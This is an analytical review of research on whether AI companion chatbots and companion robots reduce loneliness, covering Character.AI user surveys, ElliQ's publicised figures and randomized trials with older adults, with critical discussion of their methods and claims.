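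### Why people use the chatbot

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) is an earlier survey that shares five authors with *Living with AI Companions*. Nature Human Behaviour published it as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). It covers 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month, three-quarters of them 35 or younger. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages. The survey measured wellbeing as the average of six ratings, each from 1 to 7, for life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

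People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored about half a point lower than people who named entertainment, productivity or curiosity. This held after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how intensively people used the chatbots. The gap was smaller when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots or from the donated chats.

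By contrast, people who scored higher on the intensity scale reported better wellbeing. The scale combines daily time spent with chatbots, the number of chatbots a person confides in, and agreement with statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available." The link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared in the donated chats sample.

The two kinds of user differ in a way that the overall figures don't show. Adding up the survey's coefficients gives the change in wellbeing, in points, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in intensity or self-disclosure. Self-disclosure here means how comfortable people feel telling chatbots personal things.

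| | Main use is companionship | Main use is something else |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| More self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Among people who used a chatbot for entertainment or help, more intense users had higher wellbeing, perhaps because they were enjoying a hobby. Among those who used one for company, intensity had no link with wellbeing, and the people most willing to confide had lower wellbeing. A companion maker that scored users on disclosure would therefore have given its top scores to some of the users with the lowest wellbeing.

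The donated chats suggest why. Of the conversations with high disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. One user, whose foster parents had called them "bad," asked whether the chatbot could become a pretend parent. People in trouble have more to confide, so disclosure may reflect distress without causing it. Confiding might even have helped them. But the conversational depth that counts towards "trust" in ElliQ could also rise because users are in distress, and a team watching the average would mistake that rise for success.

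The evidence for these differences between the two kinds of user is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap. The differences appeared only when the researchers sorted people by their stated main reason. Neither was statistically significant when the researchers used people's descriptions of their chatbots instead. The difference for intensity was also not significant in the donated chats.

The survey also suggests that closeness is hard to separate from use. The researchers tested whether the intensity scale measured two things, behavior (time and number of chatbots) and attitude (attachment and routine). The two were only slightly distinct, with a correlation of 0.88. This extends the overlap that Chu and colleagues found between bond and engagement scores to time spent, though participants estimated their own time.

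### People with few friends

One argument for companion chatbots is that they help people who have nobody else. The survey's respondents answered two questions from the Lubben scale about how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people with larger networks reported much better wellbeing.

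The gap in wellbeing associated with companionship use was about the same whatever the size of someone's social network. In a further test, the data were about 6.5 times more likely if network size made no difference to the gap than if it did. This counts equally against the idea that companions make up for missing friends and the idea that they are especially harmful to isolated people.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* presents the results more strongly. It quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI." The survey can't support that, because it measured each person only once and its wellbeing score mixes loneliness with five other things. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that they can't establish causality.

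They did find that the link between intensity of use and wellbeing varied with network size. Having a large network went with better wellbeing, but less so among intensive users. The researchers take this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But it could also mean that people with few friends got the most from their chatbots. More intensive use went with 0.36 points more wellbeing among people whose network was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points more among those whose network was one standard deviation larger. The data fit both interpretations equally well because both are based on the same coefficient.

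### A year later

Zhang and colleagues followed up with their Character.AI users a year later, so they could check whether heavier chatbot users ended up with different wellbeing from lighter users who had started at the same level. The two studies probably share some participants, because the recruitment rules were the same and the fieldwork periods overlapped by some months, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first.

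The table gives their results in standard deviations. The middle columns relate chatbot use at the start to wellbeing a year later. The last column relates chatbot use to time spent with others in person, both measured at follow-up.

| | Direct link with later wellbeing | Link through continued use | Link with in-person time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.17 |
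| Companionship use | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.15 |

How people used chatbots at the start had no clear direct link with their wellbeing a year later. But people who used them more at the start tended to use them more at the end, and those heavier users had slightly lower wellbeing. With the direct and indirect links combined, someone one standard deviation higher on intensity would have wellbeing only about 0.06 standard deviations lower after a year, a difference that would be hard to notice in any one person's life.

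Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time that way had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displaced human company, and they say in their subtitle that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing "Through Lower Human Interaction."

Their design can't establish that order of events. They asked about in-person time only in the second survey, along with chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who moved to a new town, saw fewer people and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same data as someone whose chatbot use crowded out their friends. The question also covered only face-to-face contact, so a daily phone call to a sister wasn't counted.

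To check the timing, the researchers replaced use at follow-up with simulated values between the two surveys. The link between chatbot use and wellbeing stayed negative throughout, but weakened as the simulated values moved closer to the first survey. One would expect this pattern if chatbots harmed wellbeing gradually, but also if low wellbeing led people to use chatbots.

Most of the original respondents also dropped out, largely because they were no longer active on the recruitment site. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but the results would still be too negative if heavy users with high wellbeing were especially likely to drop out.

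### Lonely first, or companion first?

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) used repeated surveys over 12 months to address the direction of the effect more directly. PsyPost reports that it found lonelier people went on to seek more companionship from chatbots, and that people who did so were lonelier at the next survey. Reverse causation therefore explains part of what the surveys of users found, but perhaps not all of it.

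The same study also measured how socially connected people felt, and more chatbot use was not followed by a decline. This is a reason to doubt that companions drive people away from others, because one would expect such an effect to appear in both measures. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* summarizes a two-year study led by Aalto University, which also suggests short-term comfort followed by possible harm. This fits the Folk and Dunn result. But this study too observed people who had chosen to use a companion, and more studies in which people choose their own level of use can't replace a long trial that assigns it at random.

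### Telling reliance from overreliance

If companions help many users a little and harm a few a lot, averages may hide the harm. A company would want to find those few users, and it could look for them in its chat logs. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well transcripts can be used to identify such users.

The researchers define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for support or to manage feelings, and they don't consider it a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. They treat harm, meaning what happens to the person as a result, as a separate category. They used earlier research to list 14 behaviors relevant to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. After chats that consisted only of role-play were removed, three to five people coded each of 114 transcripts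 from Replika and Character.AI, donated by 110 adults.

At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 63% of the transcripts, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%, or 12 people. The three most common behaviors were sharing one's private life, treating the AI as a genuine companion and trusting its personal advice, which together made up 74% of all instances. Nguyen and colleagues say that none of these three is inherently harmful, so the 63% figure should not be read as the share of users who were overreliant. The three behaviors are also close to what a connection metric is meant to measure.

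The behaviors that best distinguish overreliance hardly appeared. Out of 1,711 instances, the coders found 16 claims that the AI was uniquely able to meet the person's needs, five statements that the person didn't need to talk to anyone else, and one case of compulsive return. This may mean that such behavior is rare, but transcripts are also a poor place to find it, because people don't usually tell a chatbot that they have stopped contacting friends or family. Among the participants whose chats had usable dates, half had donated a history spanning less than about two and a half hours, which is too short to show compulsive return.

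Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether open-source language models could find the behaviors automatically. At least one setup met the researchers' own standard for 12 of the 14 behaviors. The models never detected the other two, compulsive return and not needing other people. The test included only one example of the first and five of the second, so a better result was unlikely. Still, a company using these models could detect affection but not whether the chatbot was displacing human relationships.

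Even the detectors that did well in testing would be less reliable in practice, because positive examples made up one in five of the test cases, while exclusivity claims made up only about one in 800 of the users' messages. If a detector caught all 16 of these claims and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other messages, it would raise about 127 false alarms, and roughly nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

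The harm category has problems too. One person said they hadn't realized how lonely they were until they started talking to the chatbot. The researchers count this as a negative emotion arising from the relationship, but it might also be a useful insight. A man who had just told Replika that his wife was cheating on him was upset when it asked for his name, but that harm came more from bad software than from overreliance. Emotional dependence, one of the behaviors, was most often paired with dependency, one of the harms, but the two are so similar that they were bound to occur together.

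Transcripts can therefore show that someone relies on a chatbot, and sometimes how. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also looking at usage patterns over time and asking users about their lives, to find out whether the reliance has become compulsive or has replaced contact with other people. A rise in late-night sessions would be more informative if the user were also asked whether they had seen anyone that week.

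### What a rising score would predict

If a chatbot company finds that its users are talking more often, confiding more and feeling closer to the product, it can reasonably expect some of them to feel less lonely straight after a chat. It has no good grounds to expect them to be less lonely after two to four weeks. After a year, the best estimate is a difference close to zero, more likely slightly negative than positive.

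Disclosure is the worst proxy for benefit of the three measures, because people in distress have more to disclose. Frequent use goes with better or worse wellbeing depending on why people use the product, so a company can't interpret frequency without knowing their reasons. Closeness has the most mixed record. Feeling understood went with slightly more human contact in the ChatGPT trial, while trust and friendship went with dependence. None of the three reliably measures harm either, because the links are weak and unhappiness may lead people to use chatbots more.

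The evidence doesn't include a long trial that makes some users feel closer to a chatbot than other users do. PsyPost describes a series of experiments that did manipulate closeness. Students who pictured an emotionally intelligent chatbot in their own room through augmented reality felt closer to it than those who only used text. They also expected a larger boost to their psychological wellbeing and a sharper decline in their social wellbeing. But these were only predictions, and people may be bad at predicting their own wellbeing.

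For adults in general, companion makers have no evidence comparable to that which supports measuring the alliance between therapist and client in psychotherapy. The studies so far also include few of the older adults for whom companies build robots. Only 7% of the respondents in *The Rise of AI Companions* were over 50.

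## Do robots and chatbots make older people less lonely?

Companion robots probably make some older people slightly less lonely, at least for a few weeks. The best trial supports this, although people rather than software wrote its robot's replies. No trial of the ElliQ robot seems to have published its results. The best-known figure is a 95% reduction in loneliness among New Yorkers who got an ElliQ from the state, but it seems to come from a survey that didn't measure how lonely they were beforehand.

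### New York's 95%

In September 2023 Greg Olsen, the acting director of New York's Office for the Aging, gave the 95% figure to at least two news outlets, which reported it differently. According to Fry, Olsen said that 95% of the robot's users reported a reduction in loneliness. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) reports that the programme has produced a 95% reduction in loneliness. Fry's version is about how many users felt less lonely, while WAMC's is about how much loneliness fell. If 95 users out of 100 felt very slightly less lonely, Fry's version would be true and WAMC's would be badly wrong.

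A fall that large is impossible on the UCLA scale. Totals run from 20 to 80, so going from the loneliest possible score to the least lonely would be a fall of only 75%.

Broadbent and colleagues repeat the wrong version and add that it describes 107 people who had the robot for at least 30 days. Hoodline (2026) was still repeating it in March 2026, when the state had placed roughly 750 robots. According to Fry, more than 300 New Yorkers already had one in September 2023, so the 107 were probably a minority of users. Broadbent and colleagues don't explain how the state chose the 107.

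In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), Intuition Robotics explains what a 95% reduction in loneliness means by saying that people engage with ElliQ over 30 times a day, six times a week, and that 75% of these interactions relate to wellbeing. Both figures measure engagement rather than loneliness. If the company had a before-and-after loneliness score, it would presumably have given it here. The post also invited people to sign up for the last robots in the state's 2023 programme.

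### A survey by the robot

Some of the 107 New Yorkers were also among the 173 users in ElliQ's larger survey, so the state probably used the same questions. Those questions come from the CoBot-I-7, or Companion Robot Impact Scale, which has seven short items covering loneliness, health, cognition, mood and quality of life. Broadbent and colleagues chose this scale because they considered the alternatives too complex for users to complete. ElliQ itself presented the items to users.

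One of the survey's statements was that the user feels less lonely in ElliQ's company, and 80% of those who answered agreed or strongly agreed with it. A person could say the same of a radio, and could agree while being just as lonely overall as a year earlier. The survey had no loneliness score from before the robot arrived, so respondents had to judge the robot's effect from memory.

Dorothy Elicati, whom Fry visited, had lost her husband the previous November and had lived with ElliQ for four months. She wondered whether she could have made it through without the robot. It may have made the difference, but many people's grief also eases during the first year, and nobody can observe how she would have done without it.

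People may also answer less candidly when the robot itself asks whether it has helped. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* that people tend to respond to computers as social beings. Someone who is fond of ElliQ may not want to tell it that it hasn't helped. Some users may also have worried that they would lose their free robot if they gave a negative answer.

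The 80% figure leaves out the 105 people, out of 278 approached, who didn't answer and who had used the robot on fewer days. How they felt is unknown, so the share of all 278 who felt less lonely with the robot could be anywhere from about 50%, if no nonrespondents did, to about 88%, if all of them did. If nonrespondents agreed half as often as respondents, it would be 65%. The best guess is somewhat below 80%, since people who had got little from the robot had less reason to use it or to answer its questions.

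*The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on Intuition Robotics' site, reports a much higher figure from the same survey. It says ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents.

| Who counts as less lonely | Share of the 173 who answered | Share of all 278 if nobody else was less lonely | Share of all 278 if everybody else was |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who agreed or strongly agreed (Broadbent and colleagues) | 80% | 50% | 88% |
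| The company's count (Andruszkiewicz) | 95.9% | 60% | 97% |

The two counts differ by about 28 people. Andruszkiewicz doesn't define reduced loneliness, but the most likely explanation is a looser definition. On quality of life, Broadbent and colleagues report that 74% of respondents said things were better or very much better, and 90% did when "somewhat better" is included. Counting people who agreed only somewhat about loneliness could likewise turn 80% into 95.9%. The company might also have counted anyone who gave a favorable answer to any of several questions. Besides loneliness, Andruszkiewicz charts answers on whether ElliQ is good company and cheers people up when they are sad. Either method would also explain New York's 95%.

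The survey was less rigorous than some descriptions of it suggest. Andruszkiewicz calls the respondents "a randomized group of users", and Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, reports that the study had "randomized controls", but it had no control group. The company may have picked users at random to receive the survey, which would make them more representative but wouldn't show what effect the robot had on them. Elizabeth Broadbent, the paper's lead author, was more careful, telling Demaitre that the company had mainly run the study and that a randomized trial would be the next step.

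An earlier survey was even weaker. In the *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (Skuler, 2022), the company says it used the standard UCLA loneliness scale with 40 users who chose to take part. But the results show how many people agreed that ElliQ gave them companionship and made them feel less alone, and the UCLA scale doesn't mention a robot. None of the 40 disagreed with the statements, which is unsurprising in a group of volunteers who had kept the robot for an average of 221 days.

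The company has used the actual UCLA loneliness scale. Generations, a publication on ageing, reports that ElliQ's early testers scored high on it before they got the robot. Retesting them a few months later would have shown whether their scores had changed. Broadbent and colleagues write that the results of this testing never appeared in an academic publication.

### Use and closeness as signs of benefit

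Studies that follow people over time and compare frequent users of a device with less frequent ones are more informative. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes one such study of 291 older adults who lived alone and had an AI smart speaker. Frequent use was associated with a decrease in loneliness two months later. Depression fell among both frequent and intermittent users.

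This is the best evidence for treating use as a proxy for benefit, and it concerns the people companion robots are meant for. A maker who knew only how often an 80-year-old talked to her speaker could reasonably guess that she was doing better if she talked to it a lot. Among the Character.AI users in the previous section, by contrast, heavier use went with slightly lower wellbeing a year later. The products may explain the difference, since a smart speaker also plays music and reads out the weather, and using it often may be part of an orderly day. Two months may also be too short for harm to appear.

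But these people chose how often to use the speaker. Those who enjoyed it would have used it more, and failing hearing might have made someone both give up on it and become lonelier. The link might also disappear if the maker tried to exploit it, or with a device like ElliQ that starts most of the conversations itself.

Research on closeness in older users has had mixed results. Satake and colleagues cite a study of voice assistants in which lonelier participants were more likely to greet the device as they would a person, and those who greeted it this way became less lonely over time. Supporters of connection metrics could fairly point to this result, but people who start out very lonely also have the most room to improve, so the greeting may only have been a sign of high initial loneliness.

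Two other studies that Zhang and Qin summarize are less encouraging. In an eight-week experiment with 110 older people living alone, those who felt a stronger social presence in a dementia-prevention chatbot reported more resilience in their relationships, but the effect on isolation was not significant. Researchers studying Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot from South Korea, sorted its users into three types by how they engaged with it. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but the declines were not statistically significant.

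### Before and after

Most research on older people compares their loneliness scores before and after they get a device. Satake and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots that converse autonomously, in people with an average age of at least 60 and no dementia. In the ten studies with usable loneliness scores, loneliness fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). If the standard deviation of UCLA scores is about 10 points, which is typical, this is a fall of three or four points. The average fall was larger for robots (0.48) than for other devices (0.27), but only four of the ten studies tested robots, and the confidence interval for robots ran from almost zero to 0.94.

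The result is reasonably consistent. No study found that loneliness got worse, and leaving out any single study made little difference. But the figure only measures change within the groups that got a device. Six of the 17 studies had enough data for some comparison with people who didn't get one, but the researchers judged these comparisons too few and too weak to pool.

People often join a study of loneliness when they are lonelier than usual, and many would feel better later anyway. Suppose participants start out one standard deviation lonelier than average, and scores a few months apart have a correlation of 0.7. Without any treatment, we would expect them to be 0.7 standard deviations lonelier than average at the end, a fall of 0.3. That is almost as large as the improvement Satake and colleagues found. Real studies may recruit less selectively, which would make the fall smaller, but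 we can't tell from a before-and-after design how much of the improvement would have happened without treatment.

Participants also knew they had a device and rated their own loneliness, and no study assessed its results blind. Researchers' visits to install and explain the device may have been welcome in themselves. Satake and colleagues rated one study as high quality, ten as moderate and six as low. The median group with a device had 18 people.

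The review also covers very little of the technology people use now. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and the figure of 0.35 excludes it because it lacked the group averages needed for the calculation. The same caution applies to ElliQ's survey, since the company published its results in August 2023 and, according to Demaitre, announced the following January that it had added generative AI. Newer systems hold much better conversations, so the older studies may underestimate both their benefits and any harm.

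None of the 17 studies used a validated measure of social isolation, so they can't show whether people saw more of others or less.

### Three trials and a very wide interval

A second review, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026), included only randomized trials. It found eight, three of which measured loneliness, in 190 people altogether. Loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower with a device than without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.57 lower to 1.23 higher. Using the same standard deviation of 10 UCLA points, that interval runs from 26 points less lonely to 12 points lonelier.

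Gou and colleagues correctly conclude that current evidence doesn't support a significant effect on loneliness, but this doesn't show that the devices don't work. Their estimate is almost twice as large as Satake and colleagues' estimate, which falls well within their interval. The two reviews differ mainly in how much certainty they think the evidence allows.

The interval is wide partly because Gou and colleagues used an adjustment that widens it when there are few trials, since three results give little idea of how much results vary. Without the adjustment, the interval would run from about 1.5 lower to 0.2 higher, which is much narrower but still includes zero. The adjustment is sensible here because the three trials' results differed greatly.

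The studies also tested quite different things. One had 50 people in the United States who lived alone and had chronic pain. Zhang and Qin explain that both groups had routines with a voice assistant twice a day for 12 weeks, and that the treatment group's routines were enhanced. Loneliness fell significantly in the treatment group. But since everyone had the assistant, the trial tested only the effect of the extra content, not of the assistant itself.

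Another trial gave 118 people with mild dementia in Taiwan half an hour a week with Paro, the robot seal. These were group sessions, so any benefit might have come from the seal or from being with other people. The third tested Pepper, a humanoid robot, with 33 people in care homes. Averaging the results of three such different trials doesn't help a buyer. Gou and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on loneliness as low.

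The reviews also cover different people. Satake and colleagues excluded devices that can't converse and participants with diagnosed dementia, so the Paro trial would not have qualified for their review.

Across seven trials, Gou and colleagues found a small reduction in depression, of 0.25 standard deviations. Programmes built around mental exercises reduced it by 0.40 and those built around companionship by 0.07, with an interval for companionship that ran from a moderate benefit to a small harm. The companionship trials were small, so companionship could still help with depression, but the trials so far give makers no reason to assume that a closer bond will lift people's mood.

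### Robot pets and Pepper

Murayama and Takase (2025) summarize three earlier trials, all in residential care, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. One compared AIBO, Sony's robot dog, with living dogs and reported that AIBO reduced loneliness. Another found that Paro, a robot seal, reduced loneliness among residents of rest homes and hospitals, with a 7-point difference on the UCLA loneliness scale between those who had the seal and those who didn't. The third, the Pepper trial, found no significant change.

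The two successful robots can't talk, so whatever effect Paro had on people did not come from conversational depth, and a score based on depth would not measure it. Petting the robot may have been comforting, or the seal may have given residents and staff something to talk about. A robot pet also has the advantages that it is cheap compared with a humanoid and doesn't tell people it understands them.

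Pepper, by contrast, is built for conversation, and the researchers tried to adapt what it said to each resident's cultural background. The trial scheduled six three-hour sessions a week for two weeks. Residents could spend up to 36 hours with the robot, far more than people usually spend with Paro in a trial, yet it had no clear effect on loneliness. With 33 people, the trial could detect only a large effect, and two weeks may have been too short.

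More recent studies of robot pets also tend to be positive. The systematic review *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* includes a study in which people who raised a parrot-shaped robot after it hatched from an egg ended up less lonely than a comparison group. The review covers only five studies of AI or robots, including one case study and one based on interviews.

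### Four weeks with BOCCO emo

Murayama and Takase ran the most useful trial so far, because their participants lived alone in ordinary homes. They recruited people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo with flyers that offered daily conversation through a robot and did not emphasize loneliness. Participants had to score at least 6 on a short loneliness scale from 3 to 12. This threshold was low, and only three of 76 volunteers missed it. The researchers randomly assigned 36 people to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to go without it, and 34 in each group finished. Those 68 people were 82 years old on average, and 64 were women.

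The robot, BOCCO emo, is a small humanoid made by Yukai Engineering. It delivered greetings, quizzes and reminders about medicine and meals at set times. Participants could tell it about their day or their worries whenever they liked, and it replied aloud. Relatives could also type messages on a phone for the robot to read out. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges with it a day, with a range of 1 to 18.

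Loneliness on the 20-item UCLA scale fell by 3.7 points in the group with the robot and by 0.6 in the group without. The robot's effect was the difference, a reduction of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). This is roughly equivalent to a person answering three of the 20 questions one step less lonely, such as "rarely" instead of "sometimes".

Wellbeing on the WHO-5 improved by 1.9 points on the raw scale of 0 to 25, or 7.6 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, though the interval for this improvement also only just excluded zero. The researchers found no significant effect on the other six outcomes, which included depression, self-rated health and how often people laughed. They had chosen loneliness as the main outcome in advance, so they didn't single it out from the eight after seeing the results.

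In this trial, people in the group without a robot didn't become much less lonely merely by taking part and waiting, so most of the 3.7-point fall remained after the comparison. This gives some reason to think that the before-and-after improvements in the review by Satake and colleagues are at least partly real.

The effect is still much smaller than the researchers had hoped. They had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which the Paro trial had found and they considered meaningful. Even the favorable end of their interval is smaller than 7 points. They suggest that Japanese people may be more reluctant to express loneliness, or that robots reduce loneliness more in care homes. The participants also may not have been very lonely to begin with, since they started at about 40, in the lower half of the scale.

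The result also depends on whether one accounts for the groups' starting scores. The group with the robot happened to be slightly lonelier at the start, and with so few people, even a small imbalance can change the result a lot. Comparing only the final scores, as Gou and colleagues do in their review, would give a difference of 1.5 points instead of 3.1.

At the end, 26 of the 34 people with the robot (76%) said they were satisfied with the service, which is close to the 80% of ElliQ's survey respondents who felt less lonely with ElliQ. A product can evidently satisfy three-quarters of its users while making a difference of only three points in 60. ElliQ's survey might have had the same result even if ElliQ's effect were that small.

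Participants knew which group they were in, and they rated their own loneliness. SECOM, which supplied the service, funded the research. Its staff also brought the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robot, although participants filled them in alone. People who have just enjoyed a free service for a month may answer generously, and the interval is close enough to zero that modest politeness could explain the result.

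The biggest reservation is that trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, read each participant's messages and wrote the replies that BOCCO emo spoke. The trial therefore tested a staffed messaging service delivered through a robot. A 77-year-old who had recently lost her husband found the daily conversations encouraging, and a 90-year-old said that talking to BOCCO was similar to talking to a person.

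Murayama and Takase's trial is good evidence that kind messages from people can reach an isolated 82-year-old through a robot, but it is not evidence that autonomous AI would have the same effect. Murayama and Takase think that their findings probably apply to other robots, because participants described many of the same experiences as users of fully automated ones. But people can describe two products in similar terms even if one helps them much more. In the student trial by Li and colleagues, texting with a person reduced loneliness and texting with a supportive chatbot did not, so it would be rash to assume that a human author makes no difference.

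The best evidence of a benefit at home comes from light use, averaging 5.5 exchanges a day, so it gives little support to counting interactions. ElliQ's maker has advertised figures from 30 to 50 interactions a day, though the two counts may not be comparable. The published results don't show whether people who had 18 exchanges a day improved more than those who had one.

People felt less lonely, but the trial found no detectable change in how much contact they had with others. Participants in both groups had about 37 contacts a month with friends and relatives outside the home, in person or by phone, and this hardly changed. The interval for the robot's effect includes a gain or a loss of nearly eight contacts a month, so the trial can't rule out a meaningful change in either direction. This is a good result for a product meant to reduce loneliness, but it doesn't support selling one as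 a cure for isolation.

### Newer systems

Zhang and Qin describe several recent studies of software that writes its own replies. Many such studies, in South Korea and elsewhere, recruit people who live alone, which makes them more relevant than the earlier work in care homes. In one, 30 people living alone had an AI care robot for two months and 30 did not. Loneliness, social isolation and depression fell more in the group with the robot. In another, 120 people living alone used an AI voice chatbot for three months, and their anxiety scores and UCLA loneliness scores improved.

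These are the most promising results for autonomous AI in older people's homes. But Zhang and Qin did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and it isn't clear from their summary whether researchers assigned the 60 people at random. If those who wanted a robot got one, the groups may have differed from the start.

There is less research on large language models. Twenty people aged 60 or over had three conversations with ChatGPT over two weeks and generally found it engaging and supportive. This shows little more than that older people can enjoy such conversations. Another team fitted a companion robot with OpenAI's GPT-4o and made it respond faster. Users found the conversation more natural, but their ratings of the robot's companionship changed little. This small study therefore found little evidence for the first step in makers' common assumption that better conversation leads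 to a closer relationship, which then relieves loneliness.

### The ElliQ trial without results

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* describes a randomized trial of ElliQ by Baycrest, a research and care centre in Toronto, with a second site in San Francisco. The researchers planned to recruit 100 people aged 70 or over who lived alone and used little technology, but enrolled 54. Half were to get ElliQ immediately for eight weeks, and the other half were to get it after an eight-week wait.

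The trial was much better designed than anything in ElliQ's publicity. Its registration, as reproduced on a website (Syfrah, 2019), lists the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale as the main outcome, measured at the start and in weeks 9 and 18. The waiting group would show how loneliness changed without a robot. The first group had to give ElliQ back after eight weeks, so its week 18 scores could also show whether loneliness returned afterward.

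The last visit for the main outcome was in January 2020 and the trial finished that July, but no results seem to have appeared. The registration, last updated in February 2021, lists 17 publications, all background reading. CABHI's *Effect of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, the funder's page, describes only the plan. In their 2024 account of ElliQ's development, Broadbent and colleagues call for randomized trials without mentioning this one, although Intuition Robotics had helped to install the robots.

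The missing results weren't necessarily bad. The trial recruited barely half the people it needed, the pandemic began before it ended, and researchers abandon papers for many ordinary reasons. Other trials don't get that far. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness* describes a plan to test a robot called Grace with 74 lonely people in care homes, using assessors who wouldn't know who had met the robot, but the researchers withdrew the trial. Missing results still distort the evidence, because reviews such as the one by Satake and colleagues include only published studies. Their finding that no study showed an increase in loneliness would mean less if studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

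The Baycrest data would still be valuable because, besides the UCLA scale, participants were due to complete an "ElliQ Companionship Questionnaire" in weeks 9 and 18. Comparing the two would show whether the people who felt closest to the robot were also the ones who became less lonely. A maker that reports connection instead of an outcome has to assume that they were. According to the registration, the researchers do not plan to share participants' individual data.

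## Do older users become dependent or see less of other people?

Nobody knows how many older people who use a companion come to depend on it. The few studies that followed older users' contact with other people mostly found no change, but they were small and usually short. The most detailed evidence on dependence is Chen and colleagues' Guangzhou survey. In it, people who talked to AI for company were less lonely than people who didn't, but among those users, the more dependent were lonelier.

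### Use and dependence in Guangzhou

The survey compared the 168 people who had used AI for company in the previous three months with the 259 who had not. On the three-item loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, users averaged 5.01 and nonusers 5.87. Users were less lonely even though they had fewer people to turn to. A third of users scored below 12 on the Lubben scale of social ties, compared with 17% of nonusers.

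Chen and colleagues then adjusted for age, education, income, household, health, recent bereavement, confidence with smartphones and other factors. At an average level of social ties, users were 1.175 points less lonely (95% confidence interval 0.891 to 1.459). The gap was widest among people with few ties.

| Lubben score (0–30) | Predicted loneliness, nonusers | Predicted loneliness, users | Difference |
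|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 |

Loneliness falls steeply among nonusers as their social ties increase, but only slightly among users. This would happen if AI partly made up for missing friends. But people with many ties are less lonely anyway, which leaves less room for a difference between users and nonusers.

Among the 168 users, the average dependence score was 2.69 on the scale from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with a loneliness score 0.752 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.493 to 1.010), after adjusting for social ties and how often people used AI. Frequency of use had no clear link with loneliness, though the survey recorded it in only three broad bands. A company that knew only how often these people used AI could have inferred little about which of them were lonely.

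Both findings can be true because the first compares users with nonusers and the second compares users with one another. As a rough illustration, a user of average dependence would be 1.175 points less lonely than a similar nonuser. A user who scored about 4.3 on dependence would be about as lonely as the nonuser, and one who scored 5 would be lonelier. If dependence scores roughly follow a bell curve, few users would score that high, so users as a group can still be less lonely than nonusers.

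Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether AI relieved their loneliness or whether dependence on AI made them lonelier. Lonely people may instead depend on AI more. Users were also better educated and more at ease with smartphones than nonusers. People who had tried AI for company, felt no better and quit more than three months before the survey counted as nonusers, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

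The size of the gap is another reason for caution. It is about 0.7 standard deviations, twice the average improvement in the before-and-after studies that Satake and colleagues pooled. Some of the gap may come from users who were thinking of the AI when they answered the companionship question, since that question alone can change the total score by two points.

The researchers chose six health centres and the surrounding communities partly because they were willing to help, and approached people in person there and at health activities. The sample wasn't random, and it probably missed most people who can't leave home.

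### Why older people confide in AI

For *Designing with Tensions*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in Singapore, aged 50 to 77, who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Only six lived alone. One participant talked to AI when she couldn't sleep and didn't want to disturb friends at midnight. Another was afraid her son would find her complaints a nuisance, and a third said that older people don't want to embarrass themselves in front of friends or neighbours.

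If these people would otherwise have told nobody, the chatbot didn't displace any human contact. But the woman who didn't want to bother her son might eventually have called him without the chatbot. Interviews can't show which is more likely.

Some of what older users said sounds like dependence. A 76-year-old who lived alone said that if AI were her only option and refused to go on helping, she would "be in a breakdown." Several people felt rejected when a chatbot broke off an emotional conversation by suggesting that they talk to friends. Some rephrased the question until they got a better answer, and others switched chatbots. That suggestion may therefore do little for people who have no friends to talk to.

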